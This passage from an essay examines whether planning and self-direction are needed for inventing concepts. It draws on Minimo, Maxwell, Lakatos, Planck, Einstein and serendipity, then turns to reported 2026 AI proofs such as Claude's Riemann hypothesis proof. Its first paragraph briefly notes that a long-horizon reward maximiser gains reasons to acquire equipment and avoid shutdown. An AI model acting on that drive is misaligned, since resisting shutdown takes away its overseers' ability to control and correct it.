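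A useful abbreviation shortens descriptions, so this reward encourages the same kind of step as library learning in DreamCoder. Curiosity adds a reason to move on to data where another such step seems likely. A learner can do this without planning, by working wherever it has recently been improving fastest. But Schmidhuber usually uses reinforcement learning to maximise total future reward, and over a long enough period that gives an agent the same reasons to acquire equipment and avoid shutdown as an agent that seeks only knowledge.

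Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues published in 2024, applies a related idea to mathematics. It starts with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. A language model trained without human proofs proposes conjectures, which are restricted to well-formed statements. The same model then guides a search for proofs. It is trained to propose conjectures that it can prove only with difficulty. It also learns from failed searches, because a search that fails to prove its conjecture usually proves something else.

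Over successive rounds, Minimo's conjectures became harder and it became better at proving them. It also got better at proving human-written theorems it hadn't trained on. So a program can set its own exercises and learn from them. Its developers fixed the procedure, in which a preference for difficult but provable statements takes the place of a teacher. But as Tsoukalas and colleagues note, Minimo can use only the definitions in its starting axioms. It gets more skilful without gaining new terms, which suggests that curiosity doesn't lead to concepts if a system has no means of forming them.

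### Learning without new data

Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* reviews evidence that people and machines can learn through explanation, mental simulation, analogy and reasoning, even though thinking adds no information. For example, most people can picture three interlocking gears and work out which way the last one will turn. In one study, people who compared two groups of robots were more likely than others to find a subtle rule that separated the groups. Language models often answer more accurately when they write out intermediate steps.

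On Lombrozo's account, thinking puts information into a form that the thinker can use. For example, it is much easier to see whether a number is even in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, although both contain the same information. This fits the idea that a concept can be expressible and still out of reach. She also agrees with the theory of choosing computations that a mind with unlimited resources and little uncertainty about what it would need could work everything out as the data arrived.

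This is good evidence that internal steps help, but weaker evidence that a discoverer has to choose them. In many of the experiments, people learned more when a researcher told them to explain or compare. Language models also benefit from prompts that tell them to think step by step, so someone other than the discoverer can make the decision to think. Lombrozo treats knowing when to think, and in which way, as a separate problem that research hasn't settled.

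In 2025, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggested letting chance decide much of what a language model thinks about. Branwen thought language models might not yet have produced a breakthrough partly because they think only when someone asks them a question. People, by contrast, sometimes get ideas when their minds wander, such as in the shower. Branwen's "daydreaming loop" would run in the background, picking pairs of ideas from memory and asking one model for a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model would judge the result, and good ideas would go back into memory for use in new pairs.

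AI systems have since solved famous open problems, so the puzzle Branwen started from is out of date. The proposal still matters here because nothing in the loop has to plan which ideas to combine. But the loop wastes computation on useless combinations, an expense Branwen calls a daydreaming tax. A memory of 10,000 ideas contains about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million yields a good idea and each pair costs a cent to examine, finding 50 good ideas costs $500,000, or $10,000 each. That would be cheap for an important concept. But if a concept requires four ideas at once, there are about 4 × 10^14 combinations, and checking them all would cost around $4 trillion. The loop could build the concept in stages, but only if the second model can identify a promising pair before the other two ideas are added.

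### The student who noticed the "scruff"

Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that discovery means revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge, and that expertise, self-reflection and broad knowledge of a field usually help but aren't essential. They disagree with philosophers who argue that AI can't make discoveries because it lacks awareness of its own competence.

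Duede and Friedman's main human example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered pulsars in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed regular "scruff" on the chart from a new radio telescope. In their account, she couldn't explain it and had no particular insight into her own abilities, but she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor. They contrast her with the farmers who accidentally found pieces of China's Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974, an important find that didn't reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge.

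In one AI example, FunSearch evolved a new rule for packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. The rule packs bins tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. FunSearch found it through roughly a million cycles of writing and scoring programs, without any awareness of what it was good at.

The bin-packing case shows that a system can bridge a gap without self-awareness, if people have already described the gap and written a test for success. Bell Burnell's case is less helpful to Duede and Friedman's argument. They allow that she may have realised she didn't know what to think, and they describe her as inquisitive and motivated. Noticing that something doesn't make sense and deciding to look again is metacognition, even if it involves no opinion about one's own competence. It is also much of what separates her from the farmers. A program with a fixed alarm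 for unusual signals might have done the same, but somebody would have had to decide what counted as unusual.

### Necessity or saved effort?

The importance of a fivefold advantage, like the one from evolved measures of interest, depends on how it grows as concepts get harder to reach. If good direction saves a factor of five on the whole search, a system without it is slow but usable. If it saves a factor of five at every step, a system without it needs 5^10, or nearly ten million, times as much search to reach a concept ten steps away, so direction would be a requirement in practice.

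Even a large saving wouldn't show that the discoverer has to direct itself, because a developer's fixed rules might work as well. To find out, researchers could give two systems the same computing power and the same ways of forming concepts. One would follow a fixed procedure for choosing what to compute, and the other would revise its procedure as it learned. The researchers would have to use problems from fields the developers hadn't had in mind and measure how the gap between the systems grows with the number of steps. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for new concepts.

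AM comes closest to showing that a discoverer has to keep revising how it thinks, since its rules were written for set theory and it did worse as it moved away from that subject. But EURISKO's history points to another explanation, which is how the rules were represented. When Lenat first let rules of thumb modify one another, the results were terrible. He then divided the rules into smaller parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the old ways of combining and changing them began to produce useful results again. Lenat concluded that a good representation matters more than the ability to discover new rules of thumb.

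## What did planning do in the invention of past scientific concepts?

Before AI, everyone known to have invented a scientific concept was human, and humans plan. We have no discoverers who didn't plan to compare them with, so history can't show that planning is necessary. But it can show which steps came from planning and which depended on luck or on something going wrong.

### Maxwell's imaginary machine

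In physics, a field is a condition of the space around magnets and electric charges that explains how they affect other things. The experimenter Michael Faraday began to develop the idea in the 1830s, when he described magnetic "lines of force". In 1861 and 1862, James Clerk Maxwell published a mechanical model that helped express the idea mathematically.

Maxwell imagined space as full of tiny spinning cells, or vortices, with their axes along the lines of force. Neighbouring vortices spin in the same direction, so their surfaces move in opposite directions where they meet and rub. Engineers solve this problem in gears by putting an idle wheel between them, and Maxwell similarly put small particles between the vortices. Howard (2012), in *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models*, quotes his instruction that the particles must "roll without sliding". Particles moving along together represented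 an electric current. Maxwell later made the vortices elastic so that the model could represent static charge too. An elastic medium carries waves, and the speed he calculated for them was within 2% of a measured speed of light.

Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, argues that Maxwell had to build the model he compared electromagnetism with, because there was no similar problem whose solution he could borrow. He combined some constraints from the mechanics of continuous materials with others from electricity and magnetism, then evaluated and adapted the resulting model. Eventually he had a general description in terms of kinetic and potential energy, from which he could derive his equations without the model.

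Maxwell's work on his vortex model looks like internal planning. He didn't believe that space contained idle wheels, and the model was mainly useful as a route to something else. But he added the particles that acted as idle wheels because the vortices rubbed against each other. The connection with light wasn't his aim either, since he had built the model to explain electricity and magnetism. A discoverer that looked only one step ahead could have made any one of the repairs to the model, but it is harder to see why it would have kept working on a model it knew to be false.

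Nersessian's group also watched living scientists form concepts, in a laboratory where researchers were trying to make a dish of rat neurons learn. The neurons kept producing bursts of electrical activity across the whole dish. The researchers thought of these bursts as "noise", meaning interference, and spent over a year finding out how to suppress them. They succeeded, but the neurons still wouldn't learn. One researcher then built a computer simulation of the dish, which led to new concepts that let the group treat bursts as possible signals. The work on suppressing bursts was also planned, but it was based on the mistaken concept of bursts as noise. People make plans with the concepts they already have, so planning can keep a bad concept in use for longer.

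### When is a picture frame a polyhedron?

A polyhedron is roughly a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750, Leonhard Euler noticed that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces seemed always to satisfy

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, which fits Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, points out that René Descartes had nearly found this formula a century earlier. Descartes knew that the faces of a polyhedron have 2F + 2V − 4 angles, and that there are twice as many angles as edges. (A cube has 24 angles and 12 edges.) Combining these facts gives Euler's formula, but Descartes was thinking about angles and faces and saw no reason to combine them. Euler wanted to classify polyhedra, found that counting faces wasn't enough, and introduced the edge as something else to count. His goal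 helped him find the concept, but he didn't need to plan beyond the problem he was working on.

Most of Lakatos's work is a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in footnotes. The teacher presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is made of thin rubber. Remove a face and stretch the rest flat. If the formula is right, V − E + F is now 1.
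2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex. The total still doesn't change.
4. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

Then a student brings up a square picture frame with diagonal joints at its corners. Each joint has four vertices and four edges, and each side adds four long edges and four faces. The frame therefore has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

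One way to save the formula is to redefine "polyhedron" so that the frame doesn't count. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and his footnotes show that real mathematicians did it repeatedly. It is more productive to ask which step of the proof fails. Removing one face of a picture frame and stretching the rest can't flatten it, because the frame has a hole. So the theorem is restricted to polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face, which are called "simple".

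This new concept excludes frames, and it also covers a globe with countries drawn on it, which nobody had thought of as a polyhedron. Lakatos notes that Cauchy's proof works for such a globe, provided that no country or sea is ring-shaped. A concept about crystal-like solids had become one about surfaces and stretching, which is part of what we now call topology.

A failure forced this change, and the proof showed where to make it. A program given the proof and the frame could find the step that fails and turn it into a condition without looking ahead. Finding the counterexample is a separate task, and people sometimes did it by chance. After seeing mineral collections that included crystals enclosed in other crystals, Simon Lhuilier in 1812–13 and Johann Hessel in 1832 each thought of a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the total is 4.

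Lakatos's story is tidier than the real history. He calls it a rational reconstruction and admits in a footnote that one of its claims is "historically false". *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) argues that he overstates the role of proofs and refutations in changes of this kind. The case is good evidence that a failed proof can produce a concept, but not that most mathematical concepts arise this way.

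### Planck's formula came before its meaning

From 1895, Max Planck had a long-term plan to explain why processes involving heat run in only one direction. He hoped to do this with electrodynamics instead of probability, and he was not looking for the quantum. *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol et al., 2000) describes how he studied radiation in a closed cavity containing electric resonators. By 1899, he thought he had derived Wien's law, a formula for how much radiation a hot body gives off at each frequency. Then experimenters in Berlin, whose interest in the spectrum came partly from work on measurement standards, found that the law failed in the infrared.

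Planck first repaired the formula with a guess. Let U be a resonator's average energy and S its entropy, which Boltzmann had related to the number of ways of arranging the energy. Under Wien's law, 1/(d²S/dU²) is equal to −aU, where a doesn't depend on the energy. The new infrared measurements suggested −bU² instead. Planck added the two:

1/(d²S/dU²) = −(aU + bU²)

Since dS/dU is 1/T, where T is the temperature, this leads to

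U = (a/b) / (e^(a/T) − 1)

Experimenters confirmed the formula at once, but Planck had no explanation for it. Eight weeks later, he derived it by a method he had long resisted, Ludwig Boltzmann's counting of possible arrangements. To make the arrangements countable, he divided the energy into equal elements. Two resonators can share three elements in four ways: 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. If the elements are half as big, there are six elements and seven ways to share them. The count therefore depends on the size of the elements, and it has no limit if energy is infinitely divisible. Planck got the right formula only by fixing the size at hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant.

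It isn't clear that Planck had the concept of a quantum in 1900. Some historians think he meant a resonator could have only certain energies. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck still thought of the energy as continuous for years afterwards, and others think he left the question open. Planck later said that the constant might have turned out to be fictitious, and that Einstein made the first breakthrough in showing that it wasn't. A concept has to be reusable, and in 1900 the quantum had produced only one formula. Einstein applied it to the photoelectric effect in 1905. *The Thermal Radiation Formula of Planck (1900)* names Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest as the first to fully realise how big a break it was.

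*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) says that Planck introduced energy elements because he had run out of alternatives, and quotes his description of it as "an act of desperation". That seems right. The paper also says that the classical alternatives all led to the same divergence, a prediction of infinite radiation, but according to Büttner and colleagues, historians have noted that Planck showed little concern for the classical formula with this problem. He was troubled by the failure of Wien's law and of his own derivation of it. Planck had planned to avoid Boltzmann's statistics. That plan kept him working on radiation for years, so he was ready when the measurements arrived, but he had to give it up to reach the quantum.

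### Einstein's happiest thought

In 1907, the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to write a review article on relativity. Einstein went through the branches of physics to check that they fitted his 1905 theory, which dealt only with observers moving at constant velocity. As he finished, he wanted to extend the theory to acceleration, and he had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity. This became the equivalence principle, which says that within a small region, the effects of gravity are the same as those of acceleration.

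In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate only because the two masses are equal. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain it.

If a passenger in a closed lift in deep space, accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, lets go of a ball and a coin, the floor rises and hits both at once. To the passenger, they seem to fall exactly as they would on Earth. If the two situations are equivalent, light has to behave the same way in both. A beam takes a hundred-millionth of a second to cross a lift three metres wide, and in that time the acceleration raises the floor by about 5 × 10^−16 metres, less than the width of a proton. So gravity should bend light by the same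 amount, which is too small for anyone to have got the idea from watching light in a lift.

Einstein then spent eight years turning the thought into a theory, which involved a lot of planning. In 1912, he realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature and went to his friend Marcel Grossmann to learn it. This was a detour for the sake of a later step, like the boron chemistry in the nanobot argument. In 1913, they almost had the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations disagreed with Newton's for weak gravity. Their replacement failed to explain Mercury's orbit and couldn't deal with rotation. Einstein returned to his earlier approach because of those failures, and he completed the equations in November 1915.

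### What was missing, if not data?

Zahavy uses this case to argue that language models can't make the most important step in scientific invention. He relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising.

Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced the equivalence principle, because Newton's theory left almost no error to correct. Its one known failure was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system like Schmidhuber's, which is rewarded for compressing data, might also have added a planet instead of rethinking space and time. Deduction couldn't have produced the principle either, since it only works out what follows from assumptions.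 Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but couldn't come up with those assumptions.

Zahavy thinks language models lack "manipulative abduction", or forming a hypothesis by acting on a mental model. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* contrasts this with ordinary abduction, such as a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease. Zahavy accepts that language models can do this ordinary kind. He suggests giving AI a simulated world it can intervene in, for example by cutting the lift's cable. He points to Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates controllable environments, as a step in this direction.

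The claim that Einstein had no error signal is too strong. Zahavy himself says that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, clashed with the new field theories, and that an AI could probably spot such a contradiction. For a system rewarded for consistency as well as accurate predictions, that contradiction would have been an error signal.

Compression also helps a little. It takes about 30 bits to state a ratio to one part in a billion, so a theory in which inertial and gravitational mass are the same thing saves about 30 bits for every material tested. But Newton's theory saves just as much with the added sentence "the two masses are always equal". Nobody had data on light and clocks, where the two theories disagree, so something other than the data had to make Einstein's version more attractive.

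A simulation that ran on Newton's laws would show the ball and the coin behaving alike in the lift and on Earth, which is a useful hint. But if its makers had assumed that gravity doesn't affect light, the beam would bend in the lift and go straight on Earth, which would contradict the equivalence principle. A world model trained on video wouldn't help either, because the bending is far too small to see. So Einstein had to assume that two situations that seem the same from inside really are the same, including in ways nobody had checked.

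That assumption is a prior, which Einstein held before there were any data on light. Zahavy similarly says that Einstein relied on a "physical prior", and that inventive AI may need strong beliefs about how the world should be structured. Einstein could have learned his prior from experience. In 1905, he had treated a quantity that Henri Poincaré called "fictitious time" as simply time, and in 1907 he treated the apparent gravity in an accelerating lift as real gravity. A learner might pick up this habit from past successes without planning, though nobody has shown that the habit would be enough.

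Einstein's case supports a need for a good prior more clearly than a need for simulation, and it gives little evidence that the jump itself required a plan. Einstein said that the thought "occurred" to him. Planning did much more for the later work, which Zahavy thinks current AI could manage. Einstein also needed curiosity, if not a plan, to decide that gravity was worth thinking about when the existing theory worked so well. This is only one case, and it depends heavily on Einstein's own recollections.

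### Finding what nobody was looking for

Discoveries sometimes have little to do with what the discoverer planned. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, collected examples of lucky discoveries, starting from the sociologist Robert Merton's papers, and grouped them by what the discoverers were looking for and what they found.

| Type | Search and result | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walpolian | Looked for one thing, solved a different problem | Eduard Buchner wanted proteins for immunisation and found that yeast extract ferments sugar without living cells |
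| Mertonian | Solved the intended problem by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, after years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | Had no particular problem in mind, solved an existing one | Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating and varying another scientist's experiments when he noticed X-rays |
| Stephanian | Had no particular problem in mind, found something that became useful later | Hans Christian Ørsted noticed a compass needle move when he switched on a current |

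Ørsted's observation in 1820 was part of what Faraday built on, so even Maxwell's carefully constructed concept goes back partly to an accident.

In another of Yaqub's examples, the plan delayed the discovery. Barry Marshall was trying to grow bacteria from the stomachs of patients with gastritis. He expected them to grow within two days, so his laboratory threw away any plates that were still empty by then. After months of failure, someone accidentally left the plates in the incubator for five days over Easter, and the bacteria grew.

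These stories show that a plan can lead to a discovery it wasn't meant to produce. They don't show that discovery can do without planning, because most of the people in them had planned the work that led to their discoveries. They are also no basis for estimating how often luck matters, since Yaqub chose cases that people had already called serendipitous and required only that they be plausible. Many of the discoveries were of useful products, such as drugs, rather than concepts, but Buchner's result opened up the study of enzymes, which he hadn't planned to do.

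### Discoveries made more than once

Yaqub left out eight examples because the only remarkable thing about them was that several people had made the discovery independently. Sociologists call such discoveries "multiples". In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 of them, including calculus and natural selection, and argued that inventions depend heavily on the state of the surrounding culture. Merton later argued that multiples are normal in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because other researchers stopped working on them when they saw the result in print.

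In the history of polyhedra, Cauchy's proof brought a new concept, polyhedra with curved edges, within one step of what mathematicians already knew. In 1861, Arthur Cayley in England and Johann Listing in Germany each noticed that the theory of polyhedra still works if the edges are curved, and Camille Jordan noticed it in France in 1866. Lakatos says that hardly anyone could have had this idea before Cauchy's proof, and that after the proof it was a natural generalisation.

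Multiples don't show that a discovery was inevitable, though. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a particular discovery. The chance is 37% that nobody makes it, 37% that exactly one person does and 26% that two or more do. About four in ten of the discoveries that get made would then be multiples. Counts of multiples may also be too high, because people have to decide whether two discoveries are the same. Yaqub cites Susan Cozzens's suggestion that multiples may partly result from how scientists settle disputes over priority.

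If the lists are even roughly right, many concepts didn't depend on any one person's plan. They may still have depended on planning, because every independent discoverer also planned, and earlier planners had built the instruments and posed the problems that the discoverers shared. Even so, the lists suggest that a system without long-range plans could make a lot of progress in a field where other people's work has left the next concept one step away.

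General relativity may be a partial exception to the pattern of several people making the same discovery independently. By November 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations, so that part was nearly discovered independently. But nobody else seems to have reached the equivalence principle in the eight years after Einstein thought of it.

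## Have AI systems that solve open problems invented new concepts?

In 2025, the AI researcher Cole Wyeth claimed that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", although they had apparently memorised more than any person could. Abram Demski then asked for counterexamples in *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* One commenter cited FunSearch's record on the cap set problem. Another cited a mathematics paper that credited a language model with an interesting conjecture and an elegant proof of it. Wyeth wasn't persuaded, partly because the paper's authors had already proved the conjecture themselves.

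Wyeth said that proving any open conjecture would count, unless someone had made it up for the purpose, but also that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production". These are different tests, because a system can prove an open conjecture using only existing concepts.

Benson-Tilsen proposed a stricter test. He said he would be surprised if mathematicians took many concepts directly from a model's reasoning, found them interesting and used them in further theory. He considered this a much narrower achievement than proving something new. But he acknowledged that some interesting concepts might be easy to find without much general intelligence.

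AI has since passed the first of Wyeth's tests many times. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis.

### A proof too long to read

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the Riemann zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. The places where it equals zero determine how far the count of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. Riemann's hypothesis was that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, where the real part of s is 1/2.

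On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof has about 17 million lines, which would take 197 days to read at one line a second without a break.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Volunteers had checked that the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis is right, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. Several independent programs checked the steps. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one of them accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

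The theorem is therefore true, but none of these programs can tell whether its proof contains a new concept.

### What Alpöge supplied and what Claude supplied

The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. That version reduces to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, with repeated zeros counted more than once. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity two at x = 3, which counts twice. If every solution is a zero of multiplicity m, there are at most D/m solutions, so a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10 allow at most 100.

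Mathematicians find multiplicity by taking derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives, so the new proof needed a substitute. It uses the "theta lift", a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. The proof applies many lifts in a chain, and each imitates some multiplicity.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas from a toy setting, and he guided the work to the right analogous situation. Those ideas led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts. Claude then suggested using √X lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians and said there were tens of such moments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted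 that he hadn't mastered some of the theory it used.

AI may have influenced even the human contribution. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced, and reaches a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November.

The length √X is a choice within a construction, so it isn't a concept by itself. "A chain of theta lifts that stands in for multiplicity" is a better candidate, because a mathematician could apply it to new cases. Alpöge and Claude have already used it for the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a family of related functions. But those functions are so similar to the original one that this is weak evidence of wider use. It's also unclear who thought of the chain, since Alpöge says they both came to examine it because of the earlier ideas.

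The case does not show that discovery is possible without a planner. Alpöge engaged in internal planning by picking a toy problem because it might help with the real one. Claude also seems to have chosen the length for the sake of a later estimate, although Alpöge doesn't say how Claude arrived at it.

### What mathematicians have learned from the proof

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps:

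1. Theta lifts and other tools give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The limit holds throughout some very long stretches of numbers, and such stretches occur as far out as anyone wants to look.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums above that limit somewhere in those stretches, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

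If the proof contains a new concept, it is probably in the first step, which is also the step people understand least. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide published two days after the announcement, reduces the hard estimate to thirteen smaller hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation on 2 December. It needs the sums only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), and it restates the remaining estimate in a tidier form but doesn't derive it.

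Mathematicians have begun to restate ideas from an AI-assisted proof, which is a first step toward meeting Benson-Tilsen's test. The test requires them to use the ideas in further theory. So far they are using them to explain the same theorem, but two weeks is too short a time to expect more.

Opinions about the proof's originality are tentative. Williams wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (24 November 2026) that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas that would help elsewhere. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in the proof. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. So far, the proof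 looks more like a new connection, which Boden would call combinational creativity.

Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. If the comparison is right, the proof involved planning but no new concept, because Deep Blue chose moves by looking at where they would lead. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) prefers to compare it to "Move 37", a move AlphaGo made in 2016 that no expert had expected. But AlphaGo also found its move within rules that people had given it.

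### Other open problems

In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points that form two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. Erdős thought even the best arrangements of n points would have only slightly more than n such pairs when n is large. The model found arrangements with more by using algebraic number theory, which people working on the problem hadn't thought to use.

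Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who said the result showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. Both can be right, because the model combined existing notions in an ingenious new way.

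A less famous result from the same spring involved very little human direction. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of another Erdős problem. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability. The model took a different approach and proved the result in less than a page, which is much easier to learn from than 17 million lines of Lean.

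The best record of self-directed work is Anthropic's August description of Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Claude found a new result about the proportion of zeros on the critical line. In its first session, it proposed 650 ideas, all of which failed. In the second, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, ran 2,400 commands and downloaded 54 papers. It then offered to write up the result and recommended that a number theorist check it. Claude was planning by any reasonable standard, since it divided the work into parts and delegated them. But Anthropic describes the result as an extension of mathematicians' ideas, not as a new framework.

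These two cases suggest that how much a system directs its own work is a poor guide to how original the result is. But the model that answered Price may have planned within its single answer, so the comparison doesn't show that planning is unnecessary.

In two larger results, the contributions of people and machines are harder to separate, because people had done much of the work before an AI system finished it. In September, OpenAI proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can develop a singularity, where the equations break down. A few hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress that he and Alpöge had made on the same problem. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In October, OpenAI released a proof that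 quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

Two results from late November may be better places to look for new concepts, because each proves that no method can do a particular thing. One is about multiplying n-by-n matrices. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the number of steps grows as about n^2.25 and that no method can do better. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and finding it required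 only one good construction. The November proof that no method can beat it has to cover methods nobody has thought of. Such proofs often depend on finding a property that all the methods share, and that property could be a concept that others reuse. It is not yet known whether mathematicians will reuse one from this proof.

The other result is about the "permanent" of a matrix. A two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large matrices. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent, which settles a conjecture from 1979. The companies announced their proofs within hours of each other. As with earlier simultaneous discoveries in science, this suggests that existing work had brought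 the proof within reach, so it didn't depend on one system's particular plan. But both companies train models on much the same literature, so the two discoveries weren't fully independent.

### Which doubts have the autumn results overtaken?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, published an assessment on 12 August, which The Next Web summarises in *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Gowers called the results so far "extraordinarily impressive" but observed that nearly all of the most celebrated ones were counterexamples. A system can disprove a general claim with a single object that breaks it, and it can keep guessing until it finds one.

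That observation is now out of date. Navier–Stokes fits it, since one flow that breaks down is enough to settle the problem. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit, because a proof has to cover infinitely many zeros. Proving that no fast method exists doesn't fit either.

Gowers also thought models lacked a "nose", a sense of when an approach is working and when to give it up. A model would reply that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. He suggested that models have trouble learning this sense because published proofs leave out the dead ends. A system fast enough to try everything also gains little from learning what to skip. Claude's 650 failed ideas in August fit this description well. The November proof is a less clear case, because Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting and so may have supplied this sense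 himself.

Gowers says he will change his mind when an AI model produces a proof as surprising as a 2016 result on cap sets. In that result, mathematicians proved a far stronger limit on the size of cap sets than any earlier one, using a method unlike anything he had considered trying. The Riemann proof may be that surprising, but people first have to understand the hard estimate well enough to judge its method.

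Other doubts raised before the autumn were about theories rather than proofs. In May, François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics, told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". In August, the article on Schneier on Security said that no AI had yet developed a "substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, though it predicted this would change sooner rather than later. The autumn results weaken these judgements but do not refute them. A proof with 175,187 files may contain a theory that nobody has recognised yet, but it could also be a very long combination of known tools.

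The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede doubt that such results count as solutions. Their *After Math* (2026) responds to the Navier–Stokes result by distinguishing two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. Mathematicians used to get both together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after Alpöge's announcement, applies the same argument to the Riemann hypothesis.

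Their argument is good evidence about what people have gained so far, but weaker evidence about what Claude has. AlphaZero's network contained ideas that grandmasters could partly learn but that researchers struggled to put into words, and Claude could similarly have a usable concept that nobody else has grasped. Benson-Tilsen's test has the same weakness because it also depends on human readers. The test can also give an AI too much credit, because a concept that mathematicians take from its proof may be their own. The symmetry that improved FunSearch's results, for example, came from people who read its programs.

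### Ideas outside mathematics

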